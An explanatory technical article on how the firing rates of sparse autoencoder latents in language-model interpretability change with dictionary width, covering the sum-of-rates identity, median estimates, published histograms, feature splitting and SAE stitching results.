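# How the firing rates of sparse autoencoder latents change with dictionary width

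## Sparse autoencoders, latents and firing rates

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few entries from a long learned dictionary. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, train SAEs because single dictionary entries are often easier to understand than the raw numbers inside the model. An entry, or latent, is active on some pieces of text and zero on the rest. Its firing rate is the fraction of text on which it is active. Whoever trains the SAE chooses the number of latents, called the dictionary width. Published dictionaries range from 512 latents to more than 33 million, and firing rates are distributed differently in wide dictionaries than in narrow ones.

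### More features than dimensions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every layer, it represents each token as a vector of d numbers, called the activation vector. The value of d is 768 in GPT-2 Small and 2,048 in Llama 3.2 1B. Trying to interpret each coordinate of this vector separately mostly fails. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) described a single neuron in a one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

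Superposition is one explanation. A feature, meaning a property that the language model itself represents, may correspond to a direction in the d-dimensional space rather than to a single coordinate. At most d directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but a high-dimensional space has room for far more that are nearly perpendicular. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions. The networks stored only the two most important features when the features were active most of the time, but stored additional ones along overlapping directions when the features were rarely active.

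When feature directions overlap, a feature that is present makes its neighbours look slightly present too, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved a formal version of this in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Suppose that at most k out of m features are active at once, each with a strength of at most one. If any two directions overlap by less than ε/k, then the leakage into the reading of any one feature stays below ε. Such directions exist once the number of dimensions, d, reaches the order of k² log m. Because m enters only through its logarithm, the number of features that fit grows exponentially with d, provided that few are active together. They also proved a nearly matching lower bound on d, of order (k²/log k) log(m/k).

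The theorem shows that there is room for superposition. Whether trained language models use superposition is an empirical question, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still classes it as a hypothesis for large models.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If a model does pack many features into few dimensions, recovering them looks hopeless at first, because many different combinations of features could add up to the same vector. Sparsity makes the problem tractable: among those combinations, one looks for a combination with very few active features. An SAE does this approximately, with one layer that detects and one layer that rebuilds. For an activation vector x and a dictionary of N latents, the standard form is

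$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first line is the encoder. Its weight matrix has N rows, one per latent, and the activation z_i measures how well x matches row i. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a latent does not fire if the match is too weak. The second line is the decoder, in which each latent i adds column i of W_dec, scaled by z_i, to the reconstruction. The vectors b_pre and b_enc are learned offsets. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to minimize the loss in the third line, averaged over many tokens. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the activations multiplied by a constant λ. Bricken and colleagues also fixed the length of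 every decoder column at one, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to compensate.

An L1 penalty controls the number of active latents only indirectly, through the choice of λ, and it shrinks every activation toward zero as a side effect. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) replaces the penalty with TopK, which sets the number of active latents directly by keeping only the k largest activations on each token. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and sets the latent to zero below it.

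A latent's encoder row and decoder column can point in different directions. Garg and colleagues show that the direction used to detect a feature needs to be nearly at right angles to the directions along which the model writes all the other features. Bricken and colleagues found three latents for different kinds of base64 text (an encoding of data as letters and digits) that had similar decoder columns. Their encoder rows differed more in direction, which helped keep each latent from firing on the others' text.

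### What a firing rate counts

The width of an SAE, N, is the number of latents in its dictionary. The firing rate of latent i, written p_i, is the fraction of tokens on which z_i is not zero. Papers also call it density or frequency. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, and in a TopK SAE it equals k. The firing rates of all the latents sum to L0, since each firing adds one active latent to one token. A latent is dead if it never fires in a test sample. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used a sample of 10 million tokens, and Gao and colleagues adopted the same rule.

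Many papers also use "feature" for the entries of the dictionary. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reserves "latent" for what the SAE has learned and "feature" for what the language model is supposed to contain. The distinction matters because a latent's firing rate is only a rough guide to how common the matching concept is. Bricken and colleagues examined a latent for Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens and 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent fired. That share was 98 percent where the latent fired strongly and 25 percent where it barely fired. The latent also missed some Arabic text, such as certain occurrences of the prefix "al-", where a second latent fired instead. The firing rate counts faint, unreliable activations the same as strong ones, and it leaves out any part of the concept that only other latents detect.

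### Reading the two plots

Two plots appear often in papers on firing rates. A hypothetical dictionary of ten latents, run over 10 million tokens, is enough to illustrate both.

| Rank | What the latent responds to | Tokens on which it fires | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English prose | 6,000,000 | 0.6 |
| 2 | Quoted speech | 2,500,000 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Numbers | 900,000 | 0.09 |
| 4 | Computer code | 400,000 | 0.04 |
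| 5 | Legal language | 150,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | Chemistry | 30,000 | 0.003 |
| 7 | Cricket | 20,000 | 0.002 |
| 8 | Chess notation | 3,000 | 0.0003 |
| 9 | One particular lighthouse | 200 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | Nothing (dead) | 0 | 0 |

The rates sum to almost exactly 1, so this dictionary has an L0 of about 1.

The firing-rate histogram counts how many latents fall in each range of rates. Researchers use a logarithmic axis, on which each step to the left divides the rate by ten, because an ordinary axis with bars 0.1 wide would put seven of the nine live latents in the first bar. From right to left, the logarithmic bars hold two latents (rates from 0.1 to 1), three (0.01 to 0.1), two (0.001 to 0.01), and one in each of the next two bars. The peak lies between 0.01 and 0.1, with a tail of rarely firing latents to its left. The dead latent does not appear because a logarithmic axis cannot show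 zero, so a histogram can look normal even when a large part of the dictionary is dead.

Real histograms have more structure. One from Bricken and colleagues has two humps, near rates of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷. When they inspected the latents informally, almost all of those in the hump near 10⁻⁵ had a clear meaning and almost none of those in the other did. They suspected that the hump near 10⁻⁷ was an artifact of training. Training also affects the high-rate end of the histogram. McDougall and colleagues measured rates over 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens and found mostly low-frequency latents, with long tails. But they had added a penalty on latents that fire often, and an aggressive version removed every latent with a rate above 10 percent.

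The rank-frequency curve plots the same firing rates against rank, with the latents sorted from most to least active and both axes logarithmic. The invented dictionary gives nine points, from (1, 0.6) down to (9, 0.00002). The slope between two points is the logarithm of the ratio of their rates divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their ranks. It is about −1.3 from rank 1 to rank 2 and about −7 from rank 4 to rank 8, so the curve bends sharply downward. A straight line would mean a power law, with the rate falling by the same factor each time the rank doubles. The curve passes below 0.01 after the fifth latent, which matches the five latents in the histogram bars to the right of 0.01.

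Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, fitted slopes to the curves of SAEs that Google had trained on its Gemma 2 models. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, the slope was −0.74 for an SAE with 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with 32,000. A slope of −0.74 means that the latent at rank 10,000 fires about 30 times less often than the latent at rank 100.

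### Zipf's law and the supply of rare features

There is a long-standing reason to expect a great many rare features in text. Zipf's law states that the frequency of a word is inversely proportional to its rank:

$$f(r) \propto \frac{1}{r}$$

In almost all languages, the most common word occurs about twice as often as the second most common and three times as often as the third, so a plot of frequency against rank on log-log axes is roughly a straight line of slope −1. The linguist George Kingsley Zipf described this pattern in the 1930s, but *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) notes that Jean-Baptiste Estoup had published it in 1916.

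In a vocabulary of 100,000 words that followed Zipf's law exactly, the most common word would make up about 8 percent of all text, and the word at rank 10,000 would occur about 8 times per million words. The 90,000 words below that rank would each be rarer still, but together they would make up about 19 percent of the text. On a histogram where each bin covers a tenfold range of frequencies, each bin would hold ten times as many words as the bin to its right.

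Many features track words, names and topics, and the available evidence suggests that feature frequencies are uneven in a similar way to word frequencies. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents and k = 16 on models built for text search, and found that the latents had approximately Zipfian statistics across a collection of documents. They were studying search, where it is natural to count documents rather than tokens, so their result is close to, but not quite, a result about firing rates.

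Zipf's law describes the text a model learns from, but the model may not represent every rare property of that text. In the toy model in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), features occur at power-law frequencies, and the model is more likely to represent the frequent ones. Frequency may also affect how a feature is represented. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes an 800-dimensional model of word data in which the 522 most frequent words shared directions in a way that exploited the correlations between them, whereas 4,073 others depended on a nonlinear step to filter out interference.

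### Width as a choice

The language model determines d, but the experimenter chooses N, the number of rows in the encoder, before training starts. Reconstruction error cannot show which N is right because, as Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every vector perfectly by covering the whole space with latents, yet reveal nothing about the structure of that space.

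The most useful dictionary width depends on the model and the task. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, trained SAEs of five widths on each of four models and used them to suppress what the models had learned about invented authors. They scored each attempt by the damage to the targeted knowledge relative to the damage to everything else. Going from about 4,000 to 64,000 latents raised the score from 1.08 to 5.52 in GPT-2 Large but lowered it from 2.34 to 2.03 in GPT-2 Small. For text search, Clavié and colleagues found no meaningful gain from using more than 32,768 latents. In practice, the available compute often determines the width, since the compute needed for training grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps.

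The widths in use vary accordingly. Among recent public releases, *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven of Alibaba's Qwen models.

| SAEs | Language model | Widths | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer model with 512 neurons | 512 to 131,072 | Varies with λ |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576; 4,194,304; 33,554,432 | Below 300 |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | Up to 16 million | Set by k |
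| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, five sizes | 16k, 64k, 256k, 1m at selected layers | 10, 50 or 150 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | 32K to 128K | 50 or 100 |
| Hatua and colleagues | GPT-2 (three sizes), Llama 3.2 1B | 4K to 64K | Varies with λ |

A study of width requires SAEs of different widths trained on the same layer of the same model, with the same L0. Several of these groups trained more than one width per layer, but L0 sometimes changes with width. In *Qwen-Scope*, two models have SAEs at two widths, with an L0 of 50 at 32K latents and 100 at 128K, so any difference in firing rates between the two dictionaries mixes the effects of width and a doubled L0. The Gemma 3 SAEs have the same L0 targets at several widths, so a comparison between them can hold L0 nearly constant.

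## Why the typical firing rate falls as latents are added

A TopK SAE with k = 32 produces 32 million firings on a million tokens of text, whatever its width. That averages about 1,950 firings per latent with 16,384 latents, and about 31 with 1,048,576. This division accounts for most of the fall in the typical firing rate. The rest depends on how unevenly the firings are spread across latents, which has to be measured.

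### The sum of the rates

Since the firing rates of all the latents sum to L0, their mean is L0 divided by the width:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i = L_0, \qquad \bar{p} = \frac{L_0}{N}$$

where p̄ is the mean firing rate. The identity holds for any SAE on any sample of text, regardless of the training method and of whether the latents mean anything. If L0 stays the same, doubling the width halves the mean. Any firing by the added latents also has to come out of the total for the others: if the new latents have rates that sum to 2, the rates of the rest must sum to 2 less than before.

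The mean firing rate varies enormously in practice. Gao and colleagues trained one SAE on GPT-2 Small with 2,048 latents and k = 512, so its average latent fires on a quarter of all tokens. They trained another on the same model with about 2 million latents and k = 32, so its average latent fires on roughly 1 token in 65,000.

The identity also limits how many latents can fire often. If M latents each fire on at least a fraction f of tokens, their rates sum to at least M × f, and this cannot exceed L0. Therefore

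$$M \le \frac{L_0}{f}$$

This bound does not depend on the dictionary's width. With L0 = 32, at most 320,000 latents can fire on at least 1 token in 10,000. That could be every latent in a dictionary of 320,000, but it is under 2 percent of a dictionary of 16.8 million, about the width of the largest that Gao and colleagues trained. The true number would be lower, because a dictionary reaches the bound only if 320,000 latents fire at exactly that rate and the others never fire.

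The same bound limits the number of latents that fire often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls a latent dense if it fires on more than 10 percent of tokens. An SAE with an L0 of 50 can have at most 500 dense latents. *Llama Scope* (2024) presents a set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B with k = 50, and aims to keep dense latents below 2 percent of each dictionary. Its narrower dictionaries have 32,768 latents, so the bound already limits the dense share to about 1.5 percent.

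Dense latents are few, but they account for a noticeable part of L0. Gao and colleagues looked at the most active latents in several GPT-2 Small SAEs that differed in width and other respects, and kept finding the same ones. One fired on about 40 percent of tokens and was more active later in the context. Another fired on about 35 percent and was more active at earlier positions. A third responded to the first token (30 percent) and a fourth to repetitive text (20 percent). Together these four contribute about 1.25 to L0, the same as 12,500 latents that each fire on 1 token in 10,000.

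### From the mean to the median

A few very active latents can raise the mean far above the rate of an ordinary latent, so the median is a better measure of what is typical. At least half of the latents fire at the median rate or above, so N/2 times the median cannot exceed L0. The median is therefore at most 2 × L0/N, which is twice the mean.

Below that ceiling, the median does not have to fall with every increase in width. Suppose a dictionary of 10,000 latents has an L0 of 32, with 100 latents firing at a rate of 0.2 and the other 9,900 at about 0.0012. If the width doubled and L0 stayed at 32, the median could remain at 0.0012 if the rate of the 100 most active latents dropped to about 0.08. It could not stay there past about 53,000 latents, where the ceiling drops to 0.0012. The median must therefore eventually fall, but how fast it falls along the way depends on the shape of the distribution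 of firing rates.

One useful shape is the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. Gao and colleagues found this to be approximately true of their SAEs. If σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the rate, then

$$\text{median} = \frac{L_0}{N}\, e^{-\sigma^2/2}$$

For a fixed σ, the median falls as 1/N, like the mean, but starts lower. How much lower depends heavily on the spread, which is easier to read in decades. One decade is a factor of ten and corresponds to σ = 2.30.

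| Standard deviation of the rate, in decades | Median as a share of the mean |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52% |
| 0.75 | 23% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 1.5 | 0.3% |

If the spread changes with width, that change can easily affect the median more than the division by N does. The median would fall by a factor of more than 6 if a dictionary doubled in width and its spread grew from 0.75 to 1 decade. If the spread narrowed from 1 decade to 0.86, it would cancel the effect of a doubling on the median.

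The rank-frequency curve offers a second way to do the calculation. Suppose that it follows a power law, with the latent at rank r firing at a rate proportional to r^−s. The constant of proportionality has to make the rates sum to L0, and the median is roughly the rate at rank N/2. For large N this gives

$$p_{N/2} \approx \frac{2^{s}(1-s)\,L_0}{N} \quad (s<1), \qquad p_{N/2} \approx \frac{2^{s}\,L_0}{\zeta(s)\,N^{s}} \quad (s>1)$$

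where ζ(s) is the sum of r^−s over all ranks, which is finite only when s is above 1.

With a shallow curve (s below 1), the rare latents together account for most of the firings. Adding more of them lowers the firing rate at every rank, and the median falls as 1/N. For s = 0.74, the median is about 43 percent of the mean, and each doubling of the width lowers the rate at any given rank by about 16 percent. With a steep curve (s above 1), the most active latents account for most of the firings. New latents are added at the lowest ranks and barely reduce the rates of the most active ones, so the median falls as N^−s, faster than the mean. For s = 1.2, each doubling divides the median by 2.3.

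With s = 1.2 and L0 = 32, the steep formula gives the first latent a firing rate above 1, which is impossible, so a steep law can describe only the part of the curve below a flatter region for the most frequently firing latents. The median still falls as N^−s. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which generates artificial activations for testing SAEs, handles a similar problem by scaling its power-law firing probabilities to lie between a set minimum and maximum. Those probabilities apply to features in the artificial data, though, and the latents of a trained SAE may not fire at the same rates. For real latents, Michaud and colleagues fitted slopes shallower than 1 to both of the Gemma 2 dictionaries they examined.

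### When the penalty is fixed instead of L0

TopK keeps L0 the same as the dictionary width N changes, but with an L1 penalty, L0 can change with N even if the coefficient λ is fixed. Hatua and colleagues, for example, kept the same sparsity settings at all their dictionary sizes so that they could attribute differences mainly to width. The mean firing rate is still L0/N, but if L0 doubled each time N doubled, the mean would not fall.

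Widening the dictionary could raise or lower L0. A wider dictionary can capture details that a narrower one missed, and if the improvement in reconstruction outweighs the added penalty, more latents will fire on each token. However, the L1 penalty is lower for one well-aligned latent than for several general ones that produce the same vector. Suppose that two latents with perpendicular decoder columns fire with activations of 3 and 4. Together they contribute a vector of length 5 and incur a penalty of 7λ. A single latent pointing in the combined direction could supply the same vector with a penalty of 5λ. A wide dictionary may include a latent for that combination that a narrow one has no room for.

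*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) extends this argument to unlimited width. If the dictionary is wide enough, one of the best possible solutions has a separate latent for each data point. Each token then activates at most one latent, so L0 is at most 1 however small λ is. Tokens whose activation vectors lie close to the learned offset activate none. This result does not predict whether L0 rises or falls between, say, 16,000 and 500,000 latents.

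Google's JumpReLU SAEs penalize the number of active latents (L0) instead of using an L1 penalty, which makes a fall in the mean firing rate more certain. Switching every latent off would incur no penalty, only reconstruction error, so λ × L0 cannot exceed that error at the optimum. This limit on L0 does not depend on N, so the mean rate must eventually fall as N grows. Under an L1 penalty, the same reasoning limits only the sum of the activations, and many very faint activations could stay within that limit.

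In practice, L0 seems to change much less than width. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports an L0 of 44 at about 4,000 latents, 55 at 16,000 and 59 at 65,000 for ReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. L0 rose by a third while the width grew 16-fold, so the mean firing rate fell by a factor of 12. In *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), Gemma 2 9B SAEs trained with the same sparsity coefficient had an L0 of about 50 at widths from 16,000 to 524,000.

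### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

The three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet illustrate these formulas at large widths. All three used an L1 coefficient of 5 and had an L0 below 300. The share of dead latents was 2 percent in the narrowest SAE, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the widest. Dead latents add nothing to the sum of the firing rates, so the mean firing rate among live latents is L0 divided by N_alive. Using 300 for L0 gives an upper limit on each mean.

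| Width | Live latents | Upper limit on the mean, all latents | Upper limit on the mean, live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 1.03 million | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4,194,304 | 2.73 million | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 33,554,432 | 11.7 million | 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

The average live latent therefore fires at most about once in 3,400 tokens in the narrowest dictionary and once in 39,000 in the widest. The widest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the narrowest, but this upper limit falls only 11-fold because so many of the added latents are dead.

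These figures are limits, so the true means could be closer together or further apart. For the live mean to stay level from the first SAE to the third, L0 would need to grow 11-fold while remaining under 300, so it would have to start at 26 or less. That seems unlikely because L0 changed so little in the other cases, but the published figures do not rule it out.

The median could be much lower than the mean. If the firing rates of the widest SAE's live latents had a log-normal distribution with a spread of one decade, their median would be at most 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, or about 18 firings in the 10 million tokens used to test for dead latents. Templeton and colleagues did not report the spread of the rates, so this is only an illustration.

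The SAE design also affects the typical firing rate, because designs differ in how many latents stay alive. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, the TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries with 65,000 latents had nearly the same L0 (20 and 19), but 90 percent of the TopK latents were alive, compared with 22 percent of the JumpReLU latents. The average live latent therefore fired about four times as often in the JumpReLU dictionary.

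### Histograms at different widths

The published histograms all shift toward lower firing rates as latents are added, as expected. Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed k, the peak of the histogram moves to a lower rate. For a log-normal distribution, the peak on a logarithmic axis is also the median. They found the same shift for importance, which they defined as a latent's average squared activation, a rough measure of how much it contributes to reconstruction.

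*Llama Scope* describes a similar shift to the left between dictionaries of 32,768 and 131,072 latents. Both groups called the shift expected. The mean firing rate is k divided by the number of latents, so with k = 50 at both widths it had to fall from 1.5 × 10⁻³ to 3.8 × 10⁻⁴.

Lieberum and colleagues provide the longest series on a single layer. They trained SAEs at six widths, doubling from 16,384 to 524,288, and measured firing rates over 20,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Most of the histogram, including its peak, moved to lower rates as the width grew. L0 stayed near 50, so the mean rate must have dropped from about 3 × 10⁻³ to 1 × 10⁻⁴. However, a cluster of latents with very high rates remained at every width.

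In their 2023 histograms, Bricken and colleagues grouped SAEs by L1 coefficient and compared widths within each group. They focused on how many latents each SAE recovered and the lowest firing rate among them. Wider dictionaries kept producing more latents, including rarer ones, which the researchers took as a sign that they had not yet found all the features of their one-layer model.

The second number is hard to measure because Bricken and colleagues had to leave out the hump of mostly meaningless latents near 10⁻⁷, which often overlapped with the meaningful hump in wide dictionaries with a large L1 coefficient. They could still tell the two apart by combining each latent's firing rate with its encoder bias and how closely its encoder and decoder directions agreed. Training for longer also made more of the latents in the low hump stop firing altogether.

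Such latents can also distort the median. In a comment published alongside the work of Bricken and colleagues, Neel Nanda described an SAE he had trained on a different one-layer model. It had no dead latents, but more than half of them fired on fewer than 1 token in 10,000, and nearly all of these rare latents shared a single encoder direction. On one input, 95 percent of them fired at once. The median latent belongs to this cluster, so the median rate is a poor guide to the latents a researcher would want to study.

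Comparable histograms for newer models are scarce. The Gemma 3 SAEs, which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December, would be well suited to comparing firing rates across widths because their L0 targets match across widths. Their training used a quadratic penalty that pulls L0 toward its target. Based on the targets, the mean firing rate should range from about 9 × 10⁻³ (16,000 latents, L0 of 150) to about 1 × 10⁻⁵ (1 million latents, L0 of 10). But the histograms McDougall and colleagues published compare model sizes and layers, not widths.

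### Whether the spread widens

The descriptions above fit both a histogram that shifts left as a whole and one that also stretches. The falling minimum reported by Bricken and colleagues does not distinguish the two, because a larger dictionary, like a larger sample, reaches further into the tails even if the underlying distribution keeps its shape. For draws from a normal distribution, the lowest of 512 is typically about 2.9 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 131,072 about 4.3. The persistent high-rate cluster in *Gemma Scope* is better evidence of stretching, since most latents moved away from it. However, this evidence concerns a small group at one end of the distribution, and Lieberum and colleagues did not give a standard deviation for each width.

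The most detailed numbers come from O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained TopK SAEs on embeddings of scientific paper abstracts, where each embedding is a vector that summarises a whole abstract. A latent's firing rate here is the fraction of abstracts on which it is active. They reported the average log firing rate for five widths and four values of k.

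The average base-10 logarithm of the firing rates lets us separate the effect of their spread from the effect of dividing by N. If every latent fired equally often, this average would equal log(k/N). The more unequal the rates, the further it falls below that value. For a log-normal distribution, this gap depends only on the spread. A gap of 0.3 then means that the median rate is half the mean, and a gap of 1 means that it is a tenth of the mean. The table gives the reported averages for 153,000 computer science abstracts, with the gap in brackets.

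| k | N = 3,072 | N = 4,608 | N = 6,144 | N = 9,216 | N = 12,288 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −2.73 (0.45) | −3.02 (0.56) | −3.23 (0.65) | −3.48 (0.72) | −3.64 (0.76) |
| 32 | −2.30 (0.32) | −2.52 (0.36) | −2.67 (0.39) | −2.90 (0.44) | −3.06 (0.47) |
| 64 | −1.89 (0.21) | −2.06 (0.21) | −2.19 (0.20) | −2.35 (0.20) | −2.48 (0.20) |
| 128 | −1.53 (0.15) | −1.69 (0.14) | −1.81 (0.13) | −1.97 (0.11) | −2.09 (0.10) |

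The average falls with width in every row, but the gap grows only in the sparsest of these SAEs, those with k = 16 and k = 32. Their rates become steadily more unequal, so the typical rate falls faster than 1/N, roughly as N^−1.5 and N^−1.3 respectively. At k = 64, the gap is flat and the typical rate falls almost exactly as 1/N. At k = 128, the gap shrinks and the typical rate falls slightly more slowly, at about N^−0.9.

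The results for 272,000 astronomy abstracts are too erratic to confirm the pattern. At k = 16, the average log firing rates at the five widths are −2.72, −4.80, −3.20, −3.42 and −6.27. The last figure cannot be right as it stands, because a latent that fires on just one abstract has a log firing rate of −5.43, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest entry. One possible explanation is that some latents never fired and a tiny constant replaced their rate of zero, although O'Neill and colleagues reported no dead latents at the end of training. A small number of such latents in the computer science SAEs would also inflate the gaps there, so the growth at k = 16 may be partly an artifact.

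As in *Qwen-Scope*, k sometimes changed along with the width. O'Neill and colleagues focused on three SAEs, with 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents, and noted that the largest had the highest mean density. From the smallest to the largest, the width tripled but k quadrupled, from 16 to 64, so k/N rose.

The spread is harder to measure for language model activations because the rarest latents are difficult to count. Gao and colleagues used a sample of 15 million tokens, in which a latent with a rate of 10⁻⁷ fires only once or twice. During training, they also treated any latent that had been silent for 10 million tokens as dead and gave it extra training signal to make it active, which sets a floor near 10⁻⁷. As the histogram's peak moves toward that floor, there is less room to its left, so the spread among live latents can look stable or shrink even as the underlying rates become more unequal.

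## Where the added rare latents come from

A wider dictionary can gain rarely firing latents in two ways. Some of the added latents respond to concepts that the narrower dictionary had no latent for. Others divide up text that one broad latent used to cover. Researchers call this feature splitting. Both add latents to the low end of the histogram, but they affect L0 differently.

### What each change does to L0

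Suppose a latent in a narrow dictionary fires on 1 token in 1,000, and a wider dictionary replaces it with ten latents that never fire together. Each of the ten fires on about 1 token in 10,000. Their rates still sum to 0.001, so L0 stays the same. The histogram loses one latent near 10⁻³ and gains ten near 10⁻⁴, although the dictionary covers the same text as before.

A latent for a newly found concept has no parent latent whose firings it could replace. If it fires on 1 token in 10,000, L0 rises by 0.0001 unless other latents fire less. In a TopK SAE they must fire less, because L0 is fixed.

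A wider dictionary can also merge concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that represents three colors and three shapes. A narrow SAE might have six latents, one for each color and one for each shape, so two fire on a blue square. A wider SAE might have nine, one for each combination of color and shape, so only one fires. The sparsity penalty favors the second arrangement even though it contains no new information. The table assumes that all nine combinations are equally common.

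| Change | Narrower dictionary | Wider dictionary | Effect on L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean split | 1 latent at 1 in 1,000 | 10 latents at 1 in 10,000 | None |
| Special cases added, broad latent still fires on everything | 1 latent at 1 in 1,000 | The same latent, plus 10 at 1 in 10,000 | +0.001 |
| New concept | No latent | 1 latent at 1 in 10,000 | +0.0001, or other latents fire less |
| Combination | 6 latents at 1 in 3 | 9 latents at 1 in 9 | −1 |

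These effects can offset one another, so a steady L0 across widths does not reveal which kind of change is the most common.

### Examples of splitting and of new concepts

The base64 latents that Bricken and colleagues found are the classic example of splitting. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one, which seemed to fire on all base64 text. With 4,096 latents there were three, which together seemed to cover the same text. One fired mainly on letters, one mainly on digits, and one on base64 strings that decode to ordinary text, a pattern the researchers did not recognize at first. With 16,384 latents there were many more base64 latents.

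In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent among 1 million, two among 4 million and eleven among 34 million. If the eleven divided the text that activated the original latent without overlap, their average firing rate would be one eleventh of the original rate. In the same part of the dictionary, the 4 million and 34 million versions also had a group of earthquake latents. These had no counterpart in the 1 million version, where even the nearest latents seemed unrelated.

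Broad latents can merge as well as split when a dictionary gets wider. The 512-latent dictionary had three latents for technical writing. In wider dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found separate latents for "the" and "a", and for subjects such as machine learning, abstract algebra and gravitation. Some of these latents resembled more than one of the original three.

### SAE stitching

Examples like these cannot show how much of a dictionary's growth comes from each source. Leask and colleagues developed a test for this, called SAE stitching, which moves latents from a wider SAE into a narrower one and measures the change in reconstruction error. They applied it to eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. The procedure has four steps:

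1. For each latent in the wider SAE, compute the cosine similarity between its decoder column and every decoder column in the narrower SAE. The similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Keep the highest value.
2. If that value is below 0.7, label the latent "novel". Otherwise, label it a "reconstruction" latent.
3. Insert novel latents into the narrower SAE. Each keeps its own encoder row and adds its usual contribution to the output. If the error falls, the latent supplies something that was missing. If the error rises, the combined SAE is counting the same information twice.
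4. Link each reconstruction latent to all the narrow latents it resembles, then swap whole linked groups, removing the narrow latents as the wide ones go in.

*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post by two of the same researchers, Bussmann and Leask, gives detailed results for going from 768 to 1,536 latents. One novel latent in the wider SAE fires on the phrase "make sure". Its closest match in the narrower SAE, with a similarity of only 0.35, fires on words like "suggest" and "note". The narrower SAE's error is 0.59 higher where the "make sure" latent fires than elsewhere, while the wider SAE's error is 0.29 higher.

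Of the 1,536 latents, 657 counted as novel, and 628 of those lowered the error when inserted individually. Inserting all 657 cut it by almost 10 percent. The other 879 were reconstruction latents, and 598 of them raised the error. Most swaps also raised the error when done individually, but they lowered L0. Leask and colleagues found that the swaps improved reconstruction on average after the novel latents had been inserted.

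### How much of the growth is new

Bussmann and Leask estimate that overall, about 35 percent of a wider SAE's latents are novel. They also built combined dictionaries, which allow a rough estimate of this share at different widths. Starting from the 768-latent SAE, they went through the wider SAEs in order and added every latent whose similarity to all those already collected was below 0.7. The resulting dictionaries had 1,425, 10,485 and about 40,200 latents. The table assumes that these used SAEs of up to 1,536, 12,288 and 49,152 latents respectively, which fits the comparisons in the post.

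| SAEs searched | Latents in them | Novel latents | Novel share | Mean firing rate, novel latents | Mean firing rate, all latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 1,536 | 657 | 43% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| 3,072 to 12,288 | 21,504 | 9,060 | 42% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 24,576 and 49,152 | 73,728 | About 29,700 | 40% | Not reported | 0.1% |

The share of novel latents hardly changes with width, and it understates how much of the growth is new, because the narrower SAE already had many of the remaining latents in nearly the same form. Going from 768 to 1,536 latents adds 768. If 657 of the 1,536 are novel, the other 879 correspond to the original 768, so splitting could account for only 111 of the added latents.

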